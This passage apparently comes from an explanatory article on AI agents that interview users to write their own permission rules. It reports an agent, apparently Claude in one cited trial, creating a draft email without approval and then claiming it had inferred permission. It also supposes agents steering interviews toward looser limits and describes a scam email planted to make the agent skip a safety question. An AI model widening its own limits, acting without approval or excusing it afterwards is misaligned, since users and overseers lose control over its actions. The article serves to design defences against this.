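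Participants were most likely to miss a fault on a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the fault was on such a topic, compared with 43% when it wasn't. For example, one recommendation respected a participant's wish to install the lock herself, but the lock would arrive after two weeks. Part of this gap could again come from participants liking the matched preference, but they also pointed out the fault less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%.

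If the same happens with Marta, she will check her receipts least carefully because she has discussed them with the agent. The interview would then make her safer only if its rules prevented more harm than her reduced attention allowed. Software that enforces the rules would help because it doesn't depend on her attention. The agent could also finish with a short report on what they discussed: "I left 214 receipts where they were. I moved three that looked like adverts. Please check those three." Nobody has tested such a report after an interview. A test should plant mistakes and count how many of them users catch, since a satisfied user may have stopped looking.

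### An agent that helps write its own limits

Every "never" Marta adds makes it harder for the agent to finish the job. If its maker trained it to complete tasks, or earns more when people use it more, the agent may learn to ask questions that lead to loose rules. Without any plan to deceive her, it might ask about receipts in detail and skip the question about misuse, because people who aren't asked it tend to grant more access. None of the studies here measured whether agents do this.

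Most designers of permission systems have not addressed this possibility. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems and found that all but one assume the agent and its provider are benign. Their trial shows why this assumption may be unsafe: an agent that interprets its own limits can widen them without anyone changing a rule. When they asked Claude why it had created a draft email without approval, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request.

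Outsiders could also tamper with the interview, much as a doctored input could steer the hazard analysis tool that Tetteh and colleagues built. A scam email might contain an instruction to skip the question about scammers, so Marta's agent holds the interview before it opens any mail.

The agent's maker could reduce the conflict by dividing the work. The first four steps need no knowledge of the agent's tools, so an outside organisation could write a fixed, public script for them. The maker would then supply the list of tools, and another company's model could use it to suggest hazards. The finished rules should also be stored where the agent can't edit them. Wu and colleagues planned something similar for the software that predicts people's permission decisions. It would run in the program around the agent's language model, which would have no direct access to it.

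The agent could still propose changes as it learns more about the inbox. It would be reasonable to let it tighten a rule immediately but require Marta's approval, outside the conversation, before it loosens one. Marta also needs to be able to change the rules herself. Her rule about school mail, for example, will need changing when her son moves to another school. But Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 systems clearly let people change or revoke a permission later.
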